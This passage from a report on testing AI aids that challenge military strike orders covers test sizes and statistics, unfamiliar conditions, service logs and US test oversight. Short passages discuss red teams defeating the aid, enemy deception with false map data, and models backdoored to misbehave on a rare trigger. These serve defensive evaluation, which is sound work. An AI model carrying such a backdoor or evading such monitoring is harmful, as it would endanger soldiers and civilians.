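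An exercise has to include far more mistakes than real work does, so its totals can be badly misleading. The illustrative results below assume that crews catch a fifth of mistakes without the aid, and that the aid has the same error rates as in the 1,000-order example. As before, preventing a mistaken strike counts as a gain of 100 and losing a correct one as a loss of 20. The results leave out the operator's time.

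| Group | Mistaken orders carried out | Correct orders lost | Net gain per 1,000 exercise orders, 100 mistaken | Net gain per 1,000 real orders, 5 mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 80% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags | 67% | 1.05% | 1,291 | 55 |
| Queries | 48% | 1.25% | 3,155 | 110 |
| Holds | 22% | 2.5% | 5,530 | −9 |

Holding every challenged order is easily the best policy in the exercise, but with real orders it is slightly worse than having no challenges. The crews behave identically in both columns, but the exercise has nine correct orders for every mistaken one, while real work has 199. Testers should therefore measure the results for mistaken and correct orders separately, then combine them in realistic proportions. Some crews should also work long sessions with only one mistake in 200 orders, in case they become less alert.

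### How many orders a test needs

If 1 order in 200 is mistaken, 10,000 recorded orders will contain about 50 mistakes. Suppose an aid catches 40 of them. The best estimate of its detection rate is 80 per cent, but a different 50 mistakes could have given a different result. A 95 per cent interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

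(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of mistakes and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from 67 to 89 per cent, so even after reading 10,000 orders, testers could not be sure whether the aid misses one mistake in three or one in nine.

The same orders give a much more precise estimate of the false-challenge rate, because 9,950 of them are correct. If the aid challenges 5 per cent of those, the confidence interval is about 4.6 to 5.4 per cent. To measure an 80 per cent detection rate to within five points, testers would need roughly 250 mistakes. Getting that many would take 50,000 real orders, or 2,500 exercise orders with one in ten mistaken.

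A perfect score can be misleading too. An aid that misses 1 per cent of errors has a 5 per cent chance of missing none in 300 trials, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 ÷ n. To support a claim that an aid misses fewer than one error in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 seeded errors with no misses. These errors would have to differ from one another, because testing 300 versions of the same clinic scenario reveals little more than testing one.

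Comparing groups of crews takes fewer errors when the difference is large. With the illustrative results above, about 100 seeded errors in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between flags and queries. That figure assumes that every error is an independent test, but a careless crew will miss several. The usual correction multiplies the number of errors by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

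where m is the number of errors each crew meets and ρ measures how alike one crew's results are. With ten errors per crew and a ρ of 0.1, the number nearly doubles, to about 190. Each group would then need about 20 crews, or 80 crews in all, to make the comparison at each level of time pressure.

Few armed forces could spare 80 crews. The difference between queries and no challenge is larger, so a first trial comparing only those two would need about six crews in each group. That trial would not show whether a flag works nearly as well as a query.

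Small losses of correct strikes would also be hard to measure in a trial of this size. Distinguishing a 1.25 per cent loss from a 1 per cent loss would take about 28,000 correct orders in each group. Instead, testers can include extra correct orders that they know the aid will wrongly challenge, and count how many of those strikes the crews lose.

### Conditions unlike the training data

An aid that does well on thousands of familiar orders can still fail in the first week of a war in a new country. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a program trained on summer images of targets in the open that must then recognise partly hidden targets in winter. In the opinion article *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic imagines a program trained on Soviet-designed T-72 tanks only in enemy hands, which labels a T-72 with a friendly crew as hostile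 with 89 per cent confidence.

The article proposes testing identification systems on allied and captured equipment, with faulty or deceived sensors, and without communications, when the data is old or incomplete. Testers could turn these into scenarios for an aid that challenges orders, such as the following.

| Condition | What testers change | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Allied equipment | Give a friendly unit a type of tank that the enemy also uses | A query that shows the unit's last reported position |
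| Degraded sensors | Add snow to the images, or make the IFF set miss half its replies | Lower stated confidence, and a note that a missing reply is weak evidence |
| Missing data | Disconnect the no-strike list | A notice that the check has not run |
| Deception | Add a false school to a public map beside a missile store | A query for evidence that is harder to fake, without a hold on every nearby strike |

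Testers should report results for each condition separately. If an aid catches 90 per cent of errors in familiar conditions but only 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and a fifth of the test is unfamiliar, its overall score is 78 per cent. A force fighting beside allies with unfamiliar vehicles would get a catch rate much closer to 30 per cent. The UK is already building Project Nexus, a system to combine sensor data from NATO partners, so tests on allied equipment are more urgent.

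Conditions also occur together, for example when snow falls on an allied tank while a data link is down. Six conditions with three settings each make 729 combinations, too many to test with crews. Fifteen well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of settings at least once, though they could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings combine.

Deception is harder to sample because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the aid fails. Testers need a team that knows the aid's rules and tries to defeat them. A Small Wars Journal article says programme managers can acknowledge such a team's findings and field the system anyway, so it proposes letting the team block deployment. That would delay some useful software, but the article argues that a friendly-fire incident caused by untested software would halt operations for far longer than the weeks that testing takes.

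Even a large test would probably miss some sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. If the trigger occurs in one order in a million, a test of 10,000 orders has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Controlling who can alter the model and its training data is better protection than testing more orders.

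### Monitoring an aid in service

Once an aid is in use, evaluators can use a log to check whether it still performs as it did in tests. Each entry should record the order, the evidence the aid had, its uncertainty estimate, what appeared on the screen, the operator's reply, the time each step took, and the software and database versions. An article in Small Wars Journal calls for records that nobody can alter afterwards, so that investigators can tell whether a model, a sensor or a procedure failed.

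The log must include orders that the aid did not challenge, because any mistakes it missed are among them. In the 1,000-order example, about one unchallenged order in 1,000 is mistaken, so a random sample of 300 would most likely contain none. Reviewers can find more mistakes by examining a larger share of risky orders, such as those near homes or based on old images, and a smaller share of the rest. If they record the share of each type they examined, they can still estimate the overall rate of missed mistakes. Lowrance and colleagues recommend a similar check on image-recognition software, in which analysts examine some images without seeing the software's suggestions.

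Cancelled strikes also need review, because reviewers cannot tell from the log alone whether a query protected a clinic or a rocket store. New images of a random sample of these sites would settle many cases.

Near misses are the easiest source of new test scenarios. A crew that corrects a wrong coordinate seconds before launch should record the mistake and how somebody noticed it, even if the aid had no part in it. Testers can then plant the same mistake in the next exercise. Crews will report more near misses if their commanders don't punish them for it.

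A change in the number of challenges can be an early sign of a problem. An aid that challenges 54 orders in 1,000 on average will usually challenge between 40 and 68, so 80 would be worth investigating. The operators might be making more mistakes, a new sensor might be confusing the aid, or the enemy might be planting false schools. The number alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening. A sudden fall is just as important, because it could mean that a database has stopped updating.

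The Defense Department's manual requires a monitoring plan and criteria for retesting. It also requires test organisations to support ways of returning a faulty system to an earlier version or a safer mode. According to Small Wars Journal, commanders should also know beforehand who may switch the software off and how to continue by hand.

An update can invalidate earlier test results. If an old version catches 40 of 50 seeded errors and a new one catches 42, the new version may have caught eight that the old one missed and missed six that the old one caught. Testers can find such changes by running both versions on the same orders and examining every disagreement, which is quick because it needs no crews. If an update changes a challenge's wording, its threshold or what the operator must do, they should also repeat the trial with crews. Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes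 to Maven after Minab, so a full trial for every change would be impractical.

### What the American testing rules cover

The manual requires testers to evaluate the model's accuracy and how the whole system works with its users, including whether users can interpret its actions and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The independent test data must be realistic, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also test the system against deliberate attacks, such as poisoned data.

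However, the manual calls only for general measures, such as precision and recall, and sets none for challenges to an operator's order. If a test plan defined mistaken orders as what the aid should detect, recall would be the share of mistaken orders it challenged, and precision would be the share of its challenges that were right. Testers could measure detection this way within the existing rules, but they would have to add measures of how often operators override challenges and how many correct strikes are lost.

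The manual, as issued in December 2024, also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. The exclusion covers language models such as Claude, which Central Command used through Maven in the war with Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). This is a problem for any targeting aid that uses a language model to search reports or word its queries.

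Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends involving testers early and writing requirements that they can test. For a challenge, "queries at least 80 per cent of seeded wrong-location orders, with no more than five false challenges per hundred correct orders" would be a much better requirement than "warns of possible errors".

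U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Pentagon to finish a standard method for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027 and then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. Harper reported more than 100,000 users for Maven. The method must include performance standards and test procedures, but the law does not mention challenges or overrides, so the team writing the method would have to add them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the method is ready, including tests under time pressure.

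The same act directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for their common uses of AI, according to Lawfare. Those standards could matter as much to a targeting aid as the Pentagon's own, because the agencies supply much of the information the aid checks.

### Who would carry out the tests

The Pentagon has lost many of the people who oversee such tests. Its operational test office, DOT&E, monitors whether weapons and related systems work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, some outside their expertise.

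According to GAO, the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. In land warfare, they fell from 19 to five. The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but there were still more programmes per post than before.

The office may not oversee some fast-moving programmes at all. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's formal mandate does not cover the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for fielding systems quickly. Staff told GAO they feared the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. Facilities are also a problem, and DOT&E has reported gaps in the ability to test long-range strikes that depend on networks of sensors and weapons.

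The office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible AI policy is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The department's January 2026 strategy prioritized speed, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

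GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs in service, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks. Ten projects out of at least 378 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025. But managers who don't know whether anyone will monitor their project are unlikely to be counting overrides.

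*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO also found that the Pentagon's test policies did not fully follow leading practices such as testing repeatedly during development and regularly collecting users' views. A targeting aid would need both, because its challenges can become less effective as operators grow tired of them.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose placing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. These teams could plant errors in exercises the commands already hold, which would be much cheaper than assembling crews for a separate trial. Because the teams would work for the commanders whose overrides they count, someone outside the command should choose the errors and receive the results.
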